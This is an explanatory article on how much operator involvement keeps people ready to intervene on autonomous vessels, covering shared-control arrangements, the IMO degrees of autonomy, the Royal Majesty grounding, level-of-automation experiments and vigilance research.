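# How much operator involvement keeps people ready to intervene on autonomous vessels

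## How people and automation divide the control of a vessel

An autonomous vessel is a ship, ferry or workboat that can navigate for at least part of a voyage without a person steering it. Its computers combine data from radar, cameras, satellite positioning and the identity signals that other ships broadcast, work out a safe track, and operate the rudder and engines. Almost all of these vessels still need people. *Autonomous Ships*, an overview from the international shipowners' association BIMCO, reports that those now working in coastal waters, on inland waterways and in the offshore sector are mostly under remote control. When the automation steers, someone on the bridge or ashore is still responsible for intervening if it meets a situation it cannot handle.

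How hard it is to intervene depends a good deal on what the person was doing in the minutes before. "Shared control" means any arrangement in which a person and an automated system both help steer or supervise the same vessel. It includes both an officer with her hand on the wheel and one doing paperwork two decks down with an alarm on the desk. One short crossing is enough to show how five such arrangements differ.

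### One crossing, five arrangements

For example, a car ferry heading east at 12 knots takes 15 minutes to cross a fjord three nautical miles wide. Two minutes after it leaves, a northbound cargo ship is a mile and a half away on its starboard bow, and at their present speeds the two ships will reach the middle of the fjord together. The international collision regulations require the ferry to keep out of the way because the cargo ship is on its starboard side. The ferry would usually turn to starboard and pass behind the cargo ship.

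In a harder version of this scenario, a small sailing boat is close behind the cargo ship on the far side, where the ferry's radar and cameras can't detect it until minute five. The automation then misclassifies its faint radar echo as waves, and the turn to starboard points the ferry straight at the boat.

With manual steering and decision support, the officer navigates, using the machine's calculations. She takes the ferry off the berth by hand. At minute two she sees that the cargo ship's bearing stays the same while its range falls, a sign of a collision course. The radar display shows the predicted closest distance, and a planning tool may suggest a route around the ship. At minute three she turns to pass behind it. She is already looking where she is steering when the sail appears, and she slows down or alters the turn. She has been in control throughout, so no handover is needed. In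 the last three minutes she brings the ferry alongside.

Under continuous sharing, her orders and the automation's reach the rudder at the same time. In the simplest version the rudder angle δ is a weighted average:

δ = α·δₕ + (1 − α)·δₐ

Here δₕ is the rudder angle that the officer orders, δₐ is the angle that the automation orders, and α, between 0 and 1, is her share of the control. At minute three she feels the wheel start to move and goes along with it. At minute five the automation is still ordering 10 degrees of starboard rudder. If α is 0.5, she must order 10 degrees to port to bring the rudder amidships, and 30 degrees to port to move it 10 degrees to port. She has been busy at the wheel throughout and has felt each change of plan as it happened, but in the emergency she has to work against the automation unless the designers have made α rise when she pulls hard.

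In a propose-and-approve arrangement, the automation follows the planned track by itself but needs the officer's permission to leave it. At minute two it proposes a detour, shown as a dashed line on the chart display. The officer checks the detour against the radar and the view from the window, presses "accept" at minute three, and then watches. At minute five the automation proposes nothing because it has not recognised a sailing boat. The officer has to notice the sail unprompted and then abandon a plan she approved two minutes earlier.

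Act-unless-overridden reverses the default. The same detour appears at minute two with the turn's start time, and at minute three the ferry turns whether or not anyone has looked. This is the basic form of supervisory control, in which the automation navigates while a person monitors it and can override it. If the officer is looking out at minute five, she sees the boat, presses the override and steers, but if she is reading a message, nothing on the bridge prompts her to look up.

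An on-call operator does not watch the ferry. From minute two to minute twelve she may be doing paperwork or, if she works ashore, dealing with another vessel. An alarm calls her back when the automation detects that it is in difficulty, but the sailing boat does not set off the alarm. When an alarm does sound, she must find out where the ferry is, what is near it and what the automation was doing. If she does not answer, the ferry can only do what its designers fixed beforehand, such as stopping and holding position.

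Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) make much the same distinction between the last two jobs in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*. Their "backup" operator evaluates incoming navigational information and decides whether to take control, while their "passive-control" operator stays on standby until the system requests help. They class both as "remote supervision", as opposed to "remote control", where the operator steers in real time. This classification does not separate an operator who has been watching the traffic for ten minutes from one who has not seen it yet.

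The sailing boat also illustrates the difference between two ways control can return to a person. In a handover, the automation detects a problem and alerts the operator to take control. In a takeover, the operator detects the problem and takes control without being asked. (Seafarers also use "handover" for one officer relieving another at the end of a watch.) Either counts as an intervention only if the operator changes what the vessel does; an officer who answers an alarm, looks around and lets the plan run has not intervened. A handover depends on the automation detecting the problem. When it does not, as with the sail, control can return only through a takeover, which an on-call operator is in no position to make.

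### What the four degrees of autonomy leave out

Most descriptions of autonomous ships use a different scale. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defined four degrees of autonomy in 2018 and, as Zhang and colleagues recount, adopted a refined version in 2021. Song (2025), in *Human-MASS Interaction in Decision-Making for Safety and Efficiency*, sets them out:

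1. Seafarers are on board to operate and control the ship, and some operations may be automated.
2. People control the ship from another location, with seafarers on board.
3. People control the ship from another location, with no seafarers on board.
4. The ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

A ship's degree of autonomy indicates roughly where its crew is, but what the crew does all day is less clear. The table places the five arrangements on the scale, based on a plain reading of the definitions. It places each one first with the officer on the ferry, then with the same officer ashore and no crew aboard.

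| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing about the cargo ship | Degree, officer aboard | Degree, officer ashore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual steering with decision support | The ferry keeps heading for it | One | Three |
| Continuous sharing | The ferry turns, but less than the automation orders | One | Three |
| Propose-and-approve | The ferry keeps heading for it | One | Three |
| Act-unless-overridden | The ferry makes the detour | One or four | Three or four |
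| On-call | The ferry makes the detour | One or four | Three or four |

A ship's IMO degree of autonomy changes when the officer moves ashore, even if her task stays the same, but not when her task changes from steering to approving. BIMCO's overview points to the reason: the IMO's list combines three separate matters, namely how much of the ship is automated, how far people control it from elsewhere and how many of them are aboard. Zhang and colleagues observe that even at degree four people still support control and monitoring, usually from the shore.

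The IMO drew up the degrees to find out how its existing rules might apply to ships with varying amounts of automation. In *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, a commentary for the trade body Shipping Australia, Shahbakhsh (2026) grants that the degrees gave the industry a common starting point but argues that they have outlived their usefulness. One function of a ship can be autonomous while another is under remote control and a third still needs people on board, and the mix can change mid-voyage with the traffic, the weather or the quality of the data link. Song similarly argues that an open-sea passage may need very little human involvement and a port approach a great deal. The ferry could reasonably run on-call in mid-fjord and under manual steering at the berth, but it would then need a planned change of control on every crossing, in addition to any unplanned ones.

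The IMO's vocabulary has changed in the same way. Its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), a non-mandatory code for cargo ships, calls for a description of each mode of operation that identifies which functions are autonomous or remote, who or what performs them, who supervises them and from where. That description would distinguish the five arrangements if it also stated what the supervisor is looking at.

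### The view from the shore

A remote operations centre is a control room on land from which people monitor or steer one or more vessels. The IMO's wider definition includes any location away from the ship. *CMOROC / Project Summary* (2023), from a European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) study of how such centres might be organised, lists a fleet supervisor, remote navigators, remote engineers and a system administrator, and gives their tasks as direct control, monitoring, emergencies and planning. With roles divided this way, the person watching a vessel's track may not be the one who understands its engine alarm.

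The operator sees what the vessel's sensors collect and the communications link can carry. Zhang and colleagues list the usual inputs: the ship's position, speed and heading, wind and current, the tracks and types of nearby ships, images from day and night cameras, and laser ranging, which helps software recognise objects. Much of this is processed before it reaches the operator and appears as symbols on an electronic chart. Some control centres may add immersive three-dimensional displays, or a small drone that flies ahead of the ship. In some respects, the operator can see more than an officer on the bridge. For example, a thermal camera can show a swimmer at night whom nobody on deck would see.

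An officer aboard a ship can feel the deck heel when a turn is too tight, and can feel through her feet that an engine is running differently. She can hear roughly where another ship's whistle is coming from, and by turning her head she can see the whole fjord, including areas that no camera covers and no software has flagged. Microphones and motion sensors can send some of this information ashore, but only if someone anticipated that it would matter. Lynch's (2025) doctoral thesis on the operation of uncrewed ships, *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, starts from the premise that without the physical cues of being aboard, operators depend more on technical systems and their role becomes mainly supervision. This is a plausible premise rather than a measured effect. It implies that the person who is supposed to catch the automation's mistakes relies largely on the same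 sensors as the automation. An officer on the bridge can check the radar by looking out of the window, but an operator ashore has no other way to notice a sailing boat that both the radar and the camera miss.

### What the operator has to have left

Situation awareness means knowing what is around the vessel, what it means and what will happen next. For example, an operator might know that there is a ship to starboard, that it is on a collision course and their own vessel must give way, and that the other ship will pass ahead after they turn. The MASS Code's definition has the same three layers and adds the condition of the ship's own systems, which is sensible because one of those systems may be steering. Engineers also apply the term to machines. The code requires an autonomous navigation system to "maintain adequate situational awareness", meaning that it must gather and analyse sensor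 data. A ferry's computer can do this very well even when its operator doesn't know what is around the vessel.

An operator is out of the loop when she has lost track of the situation, or of the automation, because the automation has been doing the work. She can lose track of one without losing track of the other. The on-call officer has lost track of the traffic. The officer who approved the detour may know about every vessel in the fjord but not know that the ferry will swing back to port at minute seven. An operator can be out of the loop even if she watches the display the whole time, because she may still not know what the ferry will do next.

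Readiness is the operator's ability to notice a problem, understand it, decide correctly and act in the time available. The four parts mirror the way the MASS Code breaks down control itself, into acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying it out, whether a person or a computer does these things. Researchers can measure each of them in a simulator:

- *Detection:* does the operator notice the sail, and how many seconds after it becomes visible?
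- *Understanding:* if the experimenter freezes the exercise and blanks the screens, can she say where the boat is, where it is going and what the automation is about to do?
- *Decision:* does she intervene when experienced navigators judge that she should, and leave the automation alone when they judge that she need not?
- *Execution:* once she has decided, how soon does she have effective control, does the ferry do what she meant it to do, and how far off does it pass?

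Measuring the four parts of an intervention separately matters because a failure in any one of them spoils the intervention, and the remedies differ. A louder alarm doesn't help an officer who saw the boat at once but pressed the wrong button. If each part went right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would go right only about 81% of the time. In practice they are not independent, since someone who has misread the situation will usually make the wrong decision as well. The four parts also share the available time. Suppose the ferry would reach the sailing boat 90 seconds after the boat comes into view, and needs 30 seconds to respond to the helm and get clear. The officer then has 60 seconds for all four parts, and if she spends 50 of them working out what she is looking at, she has ten left to choose and act.

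An operator who steers manually uses all four parts of control on every crossing, while one who is on call uses none of them until the alarm sounds. This does not prove that readiness falls from the top of the table to the bottom. In the crossing example, the officer at the wheel may be so taken up with the cargo ship that she misses the sail, and an officer who only supervises has her hands free and could be the better lookout. Measurements are needed to show which arrangement leaves the operator able to detect, understand, decide and execute the decision when the automation fails.

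## What more automation gains in normal running and costs in failures

The degree of automation is how much of the sensing, analyzing, deciding and acting the machine does. On the fjord crossing, it is lowest when the officer steers with decision support and highest when she is on call. This differs from the IMO's degree of autonomy. Many researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, expect a higher degree of automation to improve performance and reduce the operator's workload while the automation works, but to make her worse at recovering when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall.

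More automation probably improves normal running, since few companies would buy a system that steered worse than their officers. It is harder to show that automation makes operators worse at handling failures, because failures are rare and an operator who recovers badly might have done so with less automation too. The argument that it does was first made about factories.

### Bainbridge's ironies

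*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process control, where operators keep a plant's temperatures, flows and pressures within limits. Bainbridge starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates everything possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which are likely to be the awkward ones. The operator must also watch the automation and take over if it goes wrong.

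An operator needs to understand what the plant is doing before taking over, and this takes time. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process and work out predictions and decisions they expected to need later. An operator who must act quickly after an alarm cannot prepare this way and has to decide with very little information. Her manual skills will also have faded, even though she needs more skill than usual because something is probably wrong with the plant.

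Watching is no easier, because people cannot attend to an uneventful display for much more than half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. The operator also cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen, because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, which is why the company installed it. She can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. In the harder version of the fjord crossing, the turn behind the cargo ship looks acceptable to anyone who has not seen the sailing boat.

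Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, an autopilot might add a little more rudder every minute to offset a failing thruster. The ferry stays on track, and the officer sees nothing odd until the autopilot has no more rudder to add. Bainbridge concludes that automatic systems should fail in obvious ways, and that the most successful systems may need the most spending on operator training because their operators get almost no practice on the job.

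She recommends automatic shutdown for plants that are simple and cheap to stop, and contrasts them with an aircraft, which someone has to keep flying. A ferry falls between the two because it can usually stop in open water, but stopping in a strong current or across the bow of a cargo ship may increase the danger.

### The *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with about 1,500 people aboard, ran aground on a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt.

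The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the error to the cable of the satellite-positioning antenna, which had come loose within about an hour of departure. Without a signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning. It estimated the ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed, but it did not correct for wind and current. The autopilot went on steering by these estimates as if they were satellite fixes, and nobody on the bridge noticed for about 34 hours.

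The officers had plenty of cues. The receiver gave a short beep when it lost the signal, and its small screen then showed "DR", for dead reckoning. A second receiver, which used radio beacons on land, displayed a different position, but the officers plotted the one from the satellite receiver. The depth sounder could have warned them of shallow water if its alarm had not been set to zero metres. On the last evening the chief officer saw a radar echo about where he expected a buoy marking the shipping lane to Boston, and took it for that buoy, but it was a different one that marked a wreck. The officer who relieved him did not see the next buoy but told the captain that he had. Lookouts then reported lights that did not fit the planned route and, shortly before the grounding, blue and white water ahead.

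The autopilot never detected a problem and so never handed over control, which meant that the officers could have prevented the grounding only by taking over on their own initiative. Unlike an operator ashore, they were aboard and could see out of the windows. They also took regular fixes, but from the source that had failed, so the routine kept them busy without testing the automation. The Board attributed the accident to the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system, the system's design, and the training that the cruise line had given them. The accident shows that a trained crew can miss a series of cues when the automation appears to be working. Ships also ran aground before they had autopilots, however, so a single accident cannot show that officers navigating by hand would have done better.

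### Endsley's conundrum and oversight model

Mica Endsley, who developed much of the research on situation awareness, generalized this pattern in a 2017 article. A press release about the article, *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), quotes her on what she calls the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when needed.

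In the Human-Autonomy System Oversight model, presented in Endsley's 2018 slides *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, operators' situation awareness depends on where they direct their attention and how engaged they are in the task. Operators come to trust reliable automation and then look at it less, especially if they have other work to do. Their engagement depends on how the designers have divided the job. An officer who works out a detour herself has to think about every ship near it, whereas an officer who receives a finished detour can accept it without doing so. The interface also affects what operators know, because it can show or hide what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Operators with poor situation awareness are slow to detect a problem and to understand it well enough to take control.

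The conundrum is worst when automation works well but still needs a person to take over, as self-driving cars show. According to figures Endsley took from Californian test reports, Google's cars covered 1,244 miles per disengagement (an occasion when the automation stopped driving) in 2015 and 5,596 in 2017. Human drivers in the United States covered about 490,000 miles per crash. These numbers are not directly comparable, because most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. But several thousand uneventful miles is long enough for a driver to stop paying attention, and a car that disengages that often still needs an attentive driver.

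The model identifies causes but does not quantify their effects, so it does not predict how much slower the officer on the ferry would be if she approved detours instead of steering, or whether a better display would offset the delay.

### What the experiments found

In an early test, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. They varied how much control each person kept, then made the program fail. People who had kept more control lost less situation awareness, and people with low awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness most likely fell because people shifted from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers. They suggested that a middle level of automation might be best.

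Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people perform a simulated control task. They divided the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and assigned these functions to person and computer in different combinations. In normal running, automation helped most when the computer carried out the decisions. After a failure, people recovered worse if they had not been carrying out decisions themselves. On a ferry, this would be a reason against having the officer choose every turn while the automation does all the steering.

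Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined these two experiments with 16 others, from fields including aviation and process control. All 18 compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more within one stage of the work or took on a later stage, with the work divided into much the same four stages as in the MASS Code. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the team ranked the conditions in each one and calculated Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Without ties it is

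τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

To calculate it for performance, one takes every pair of conditions in an experiment. C is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition did better, and D is the number in which it did worse. If performance improves with every step up in automation, τ is +1, and if it gets worse with every step, τ is −1. With three conditions and one pair out of order, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The averages across experiments were:

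| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task by hand after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages fit the lumberjack effect, although the workload result is on the border of statistical significance. Individual experiments varied widely. Endsley and Kiris's had a τ of −0.84 for recovery, while Endsley and Kaber's was near zero because recovery did not get steadily better or worse across its conditions. In that experiment, more automation even went with better situation awareness and a higher workload.

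A τ of −0.34 means that more automation tended to go with worse recovery, but the method cannot measure how much worse. The team also counted every difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, which can hide real effects in small experiments.

The most useful result for designers comes from six of the experiments, which compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also chooses an action. The average τ was +0.68 for normal running and −0.90 for recovery. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that operators become much more vulnerable once the machine starts choosing for them, because choosing actions themselves helps them keep track of the situation. They found no level of automation below which performance improves in normal running without getting worse in recovery, so their results don't support the simple advice to choose a middle level.

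The −0.90 deserves some caution because only two of those six experiments measured recovery, and the same three researchers, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, ran both. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) reports one of them. The boundary makes psychological sense, but the evidence that recovery drops sharply there comes from this one group.

If the boundary is real, a radar display on the ferry that predicts how close the cargo ship will come is on the safer side of it. Propose-and-approve is on the riskier side because the machine chooses the detour, even though nothing happens until the officer presses "accept". She would be better prepared for the sailing boat if she had to choose which side to pass on and the automation then checked her choice.

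### Do professionals show the same effect?

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that these results apply to complex workplaces. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. In those four, more automation improved normal running for airline pilots, made it worse for military staff planning drone routes, and made no difference in the other two. Only one of the four measured recovery, and the air traffic controllers in it recovered equally well whatever the degree of automation.

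They also reported early results of their own from a full-scope simulator, a complete working copy of a nuclear power station's control room. Licensed operators dealt with complex scenarios at four levels of automation, which differed in how much of the written procedures the automation carried out. The level made no difference to routine performance or workload. Situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The improvement was large, with the level of automation accounting for 30% of the variation in situation awareness not explained by other known factors.

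One possible explanation is that automation took over the clerical part of the job and left the operators free to think about the plant. Bainbridge reports an older aviation finding that fits this. Pilots using an autopilot planned further ahead when their own aircraft had an emergency, apparently because they did not have to fly it at the same time. They planned less when the emergency was outside the aircraft and the autopilot was dealing with it. The effect of automation may therefore depend on whether it does the part of the job that the operator needs to understand.

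Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the lumberjack effect directly, again with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator, and found no support for it. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, several of whom worked on the meta-analysis, reply that the simulation, measures and results were not suited to testing it. The lumberjack effect is the claim that automation that improves performance in normal running also worsens it when the automation fails. Their objection deserves to be taken seriously because, if more automation brought no benefit in normal running, as in the early results, the experiment may not have changed the operators' work enough to make them worse at handling failures. Too few participants can also produce a result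 that is not statistically significant, and it is hard to recruit large numbers of licensed nuclear operators.

Four levels of automation that looked different to their designers made no measurable difference to how well professionals did their work. A shipping company could likewise pay for an arrangement that keeps officers formally involved without changing what they know.

More recent work has mostly refined the question. In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification of automation failures after examining several airline accidents in which the failure was more complex than a simple breakdown. The nine recovery results in the meta-analysis all come from complete breakdowns, whereas the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot was working correctly but using a false position. In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (2025), Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues restate the conundrum on the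 basis of 12 articles but add no new measurements. They argue that an overseer needs both to know what the system is doing and to have the power to change it.

Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, apply the argument to warships. They expect automation to need help mainly in complicated situations, at short notice and possibly after battle damage, so the operator has to step in when she is least able to. They advise designers to avoid, where possible, both automation that a person must monitor and automation that runs alone and calls a person back. They argue from reasoning alone, but their argument exposes a gap in the experiments, where researchers usually decide when the automation will fail. At sea, it is more likely to fail when the traffic or weather is already bad, which would also make recovery harder.

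Of the two settings, the nuclear simulator is more like a conventional ship's bridge. Its operators are qualified professionals who know their plant and follow procedures. Plants and large ships also both have several automatic systems that people can switch on and off separately. Cockpits do too, and according to Jamieson and Skraaning, several airlines removed rigid levels of automation from their policies because pilots combine the systems in too many ways to fit a single scale.

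The nuclear experiment is a weaker comparison for a remote operations centre. Someone ashore who looks after several vessels alone at night has a job that resembles the laboratory tasks, in which people usually had to divide their attention between two or three things. She may also have only 90 seconds to avoid a sailing boat, whereas the nuclear experiment concerned procedures. A ferry company should therefore treat the lumberjack effect as a serious possibility for operators ashore and as less certain for a full bridge team. These studies don't show how large the effect would be in either setting.

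### When involvement pays for itself

People at the helm also make mistakes. Even if passive operators recover worse from failures, the company has to compare the accidents that more steering would prevent with those it would cause before deciding that operators should steer more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ferry's automation fails once in 1,000 crossings in a way that leads to an accident unless the officer intervenes. She misses 40% of these failures if she supervises passively and 10% if the company keeps her involved in the navigation. Over 10,000 crossings, she would miss four of the ten failures if passive and one if involved, so involvement prevents three accidents. It reduces accidents overall only if her own errors add fewer than three accidents over the same crossings.

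If better automation fails once in 100,000 crossings and the officer misses the same percentages of failures as before, keeping her involved prevents three accidents in a million crossings. It makes crossings safer overall only if her own errors add fewer than three. She would therefore have to be a hundred times more reliable at the helm than in the first case.

In general, involvement reduces accidents if

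h < f × (mₚ − mᵢ)

Here f is the number of dangerous automation failures per crossing, mₚ is the share of them that a passive operator misses, mᵢ is the share that an involved operator misses, and h is the number of accidents per crossing that involvement adds. For example, if h is one in 10,000 and a passive operator misses 40% of failures while an involved one misses 10%, involvement prevents more accidents than it adds only if the automation fails dangerously more than once in 3,000 crossings. The formula treats all accidents as equally serious. A company that expects automation failures to cause worse accidents than helm errors do should give those accidents more weight.

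Endsley's conundrum implies that the miss rates will not stay the same. A ferry that makes 40 crossings a day would have a dangerous failure every 25 days with the poorer automation and about every seven years with the better automation. An officer who works a third of those crossings would then meet one roughly every 20 years, and could well have stopped expecting it. If she now misses 90% of failures when passive but still misses 10% when involved, involvement would prevent eight accidents in a million crossings, compared with three if the miss rates had stayed the same. That is still far fewer than it would prevent with the poorer automation.

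The same arithmetic limits how much harm the conundrum can do, because the miss rate cannot exceed 100%. With passive supervision, accidents per crossing are f × mₚ. In the example, failures become a hundred times rarer, so even if the officer's miss rate rose from 40% to 100%, there would be one-fortieth as many accidents as before. Aviation provides some evidence that safety can improve in practice despite the conundrum. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* cites the researcher Strauch, who observed that flying has generally become safer as people have learned to cope with Bainbridge's ironies, although nobody has solved them. The danger is greater when automation becomes only slightly more reliable and operators relax a great deal. If failures fell by half while the passive officer's miss rate rose from 40% to 90%, accidents would go up by an eighth.

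## How monitoring time and the number of vessels affect attention

The share of automation failures that a passive operator misses, mₚ in the formula above, depends partly on how long she has been watching and how many vessels she is monitoring. An operator ashore can have far too little to do for three hours and then far too much for a minute and a half. Giving her more vessels to keep her occupied during the quiet hours makes the overload worse.

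### How detection falls during a watch

In the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator in an aircraft could usefully search for submarines. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a test that isolated the most monotonous part of the job. Observers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, one per second, and had to press a key when it jumped two steps at once, about a dozen times in each half-hour. Anyone paying attention could easily see the double jumps, but in the results Mackworth published in 1948, observers missed about 16% of them in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. The figure then rose only slightly, to about 28% in the fourth.

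The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of rare signals the longer they watch for them. Researchers have found it with lights, tones and simulated radar. Most of the decline usually comes in the first half-hour, and performance then levels off. An operator who has watched a quiet fjord for 40 minutes may therefore have already gone through most of it. Fatigue is a separate effect that keeps building over a long shift.

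Staying alert is harder in a ferry operator's job than in the clock test, but noticing the danger is easier. Mackworth's observers had about 24 signals an hour to keep them alert, whereas even the poorer automation in the earlier example failed dangerously only once every 25 days. But a double jump was over in a moment, while the sailing boat stays in view for 90 seconds and gets bigger, so an operator whose attention lapses for ten seconds could still see the boat.

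### Failing to see a boat and deciding that it isn't one

An operator's detection rate can fall because she has become worse at telling boats from waves, or because she tells them apart as well as ever but has become more reluctant to act. Signal detection theory separates these causes by counting false alarms as well as hits.

Suppose the ferry's camera shows pale flecks on the water, some of them sails and most of them wave crests. Each fleck looks more or less like a boat to the operator, and she reports a boat when the resemblance passes some threshold. Let H be the share of boats she reports and F the share of wave crests she wrongly reports as boats. If z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, then

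d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ measures discrimination, or how far apart boats and waves look to her, and c measures reluctance. When c is zero, she is as likely to miss a boat as to report a wave. The higher it is, the more evidence she wants before she reports anything. In this invented example, the operator detects 85% of boats at the start of her watch and 70% an hour later:

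| | Boats reported | Waves reported as boats | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| An hour later, if only her reluctance has changed | 70% | 1.5% | 2.68 | 0.82 |
| An hour later, if only her discrimination has changed | 70% | 13% | 1.66 | 0.30 |

The operator misses twice as many boats in either case. If she has become reluctant to stop the vessel, false alarms fall by more than two-thirds, so a supervisor who sees only the unnecessary stops might think she is getting better at the job.

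Reluctance can also be a reasonable response to experience. To keep the total cost of her mistakes as low as possible, she should report a boat only if what she sees is at least β times as likely to come from a boat as from a wave, where

β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

and p is the share of flecks that really are boats. If p falls from one in ten to one in a thousand, the first term rises from 9 to 999, so she should want 111 times as much evidence. An operator who has watched nothing but waves for a month may have learned exactly this. The company can offset some of it through the second term, by making clear that it will not blame her for a cautious stop.

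In many laboratory experiments, false alarms fall along with hits over time, so observers' growing reluctance to report a signal explains a good part of the decline in detection. In 1979 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman found that the ability to tell signals from other events declined mainly when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A display that shows an echo's track over the last few minutes removes some of that memory load, because the operator doesn't have to remember where the echo was when she last looked.

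### Why attention fades

One explanation for the decrement is that watching is hard work and uses up attention faster than it recovers. Another is that the work is too dull to hold people's interest. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, contrasts two views. Hancock blames the displays in typical laboratory tests, which bore people and leave them with no sense of control, problems that real workplaces may not share. Warm and his colleagues expect the decrement however good the display is, because automation leaves people monitoring what they used to control.

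A third account emphasizes mind-wandering. In *The Role of the Prefrontal Cortex and Functional Connectivity during Maritime Operations*, Fan, Blanco‐Davis and colleagues (2020) say that monotonous tasks lead people to disengage. An operator may be looking at the chart while thinking about something else.

A plain reading of each explanation gives different predictions for a ship operator:

| Explanation | Effect of a small extra task on a quiet watch | Condition of the operator when an alarm sounds |
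|---|---|---|
| Depleted attention | She detects less | Still depleted, so she is slow to understand the problem as well |
| Underload | She detects more | Close to normal, because she now has something to do |
| Mind-wandering | She detects more if the task concerns the ferry, less if it gives her something else to think about | Attentive at once, but unaware of what happened while her mind was elsewhere |

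Mackworth found that a telephone message asking observers to try harder restored their performance for a while. This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the depletion account, since a message would not restore depleted mental resources. Depletion could still play a part, because people may be able to compensate for it briefly with extra effort.

### Brain imaging of a lookout

Fan and colleagues tested conditions closer to those of a ship's watch. They put 40 people in a bridge simulator at Liverpool John Moores University. Half were officers with an average of almost 18 years at sea, and half were cadets or able seamen with an average of just over two. Each person kept watch alone over an empty sea until another ship appeared on a collision course at one of ten places in the forward view. They pressed a button when they saw it, watched its approach and turned when they judged it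 necessary. Half of each group also had to report their position about every three minutes. On average, participants saw the ship after 19 minutes and 42 seconds.

Fan and colleagues used a cap that shone near-infrared light into the forehead to measure blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in sustaining attention and choosing actions. Activity on its right side was lower in the third and fourth quarters of the watch than in the first two, and it rose again once people had a ship to deal with. Links between neighbouring measuring points also became less clustered during the watch, but only among people without the reporting task.

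The second result fits the underload account, because a small regular duty seems to have prevented a decline that occurred without it. But the duty did not help people see the ship sooner. Those with the reporting task spotted it at about 4.5 nautical miles and those without it at about 4.8, a difference well within chance. There is no clear support for the depletion account either, since the extra work did no measurable harm.

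Two measures of how strongly brain activity at the different points rose and fell together accounted for 29% of the variation in the distance at which people spotted the ship. That is a strong association for a simulator experiment, and it might one day let a control room detect that an operator is losing attention. But the measures came from the quarter of the watch in which the ship appeared, so the brain activity may have been partly a result of spotting the ship early. Head movements can also change the signal. Because each person had only one ship to find, the experiment could not measure how detection changed over time, let alone separate people's ability to tell that a ship was there from their reluctance to report it.

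Experience made a difference only after detection. Both groups spotted the ship at about the same distance, but the experienced officers turned at 2.76 miles on average and the others at 1.85. The average times and distances imply a closing speed of about 30 knots, so the experienced officers turned nearly two minutes earlier. Experience may help officers understand a situation and decide what to do more than it helps them notice another ship.

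### Four hours with four drones

Drone researchers have run longer sessions. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had people supervise simulated drones for four hours. The system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, each person chose where four drones would search, labelled the targets they found as hostile or friendly, and ordered attacks on the hostile ones. The researchers filmed the participants and noted when they turned away from the screen to check a phone, read a book or get something to eat.

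Participants were distracted for almost half the time, and their ability to keep their attention on the task fell over the four hours. However, they reacted faster to system-generated events as the session went on, perhaps because of practice. The task required their input for about 5% of the session (12 minutes), but they spent 11% (26 minutes) interacting with the simulation, apparently making work for themselves because they had too little to do.

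The top performer paid attention for most of the session. The runner-up scored only 1% less despite being distracted for almost a third of the session. He periodically switched back to the drones, and Cummings and colleagues describe him as paying just enough attention to help the automation when necessary. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session.

The experiment cannot confirm MIT News's interpretation that distractions may help operators perform better, because the researchers did not control who was distracted. People who were good at the task may simply have been able to take more breaks from it. The finding does count against the idea that a supervisor must stare at the screen for four hours to do well.

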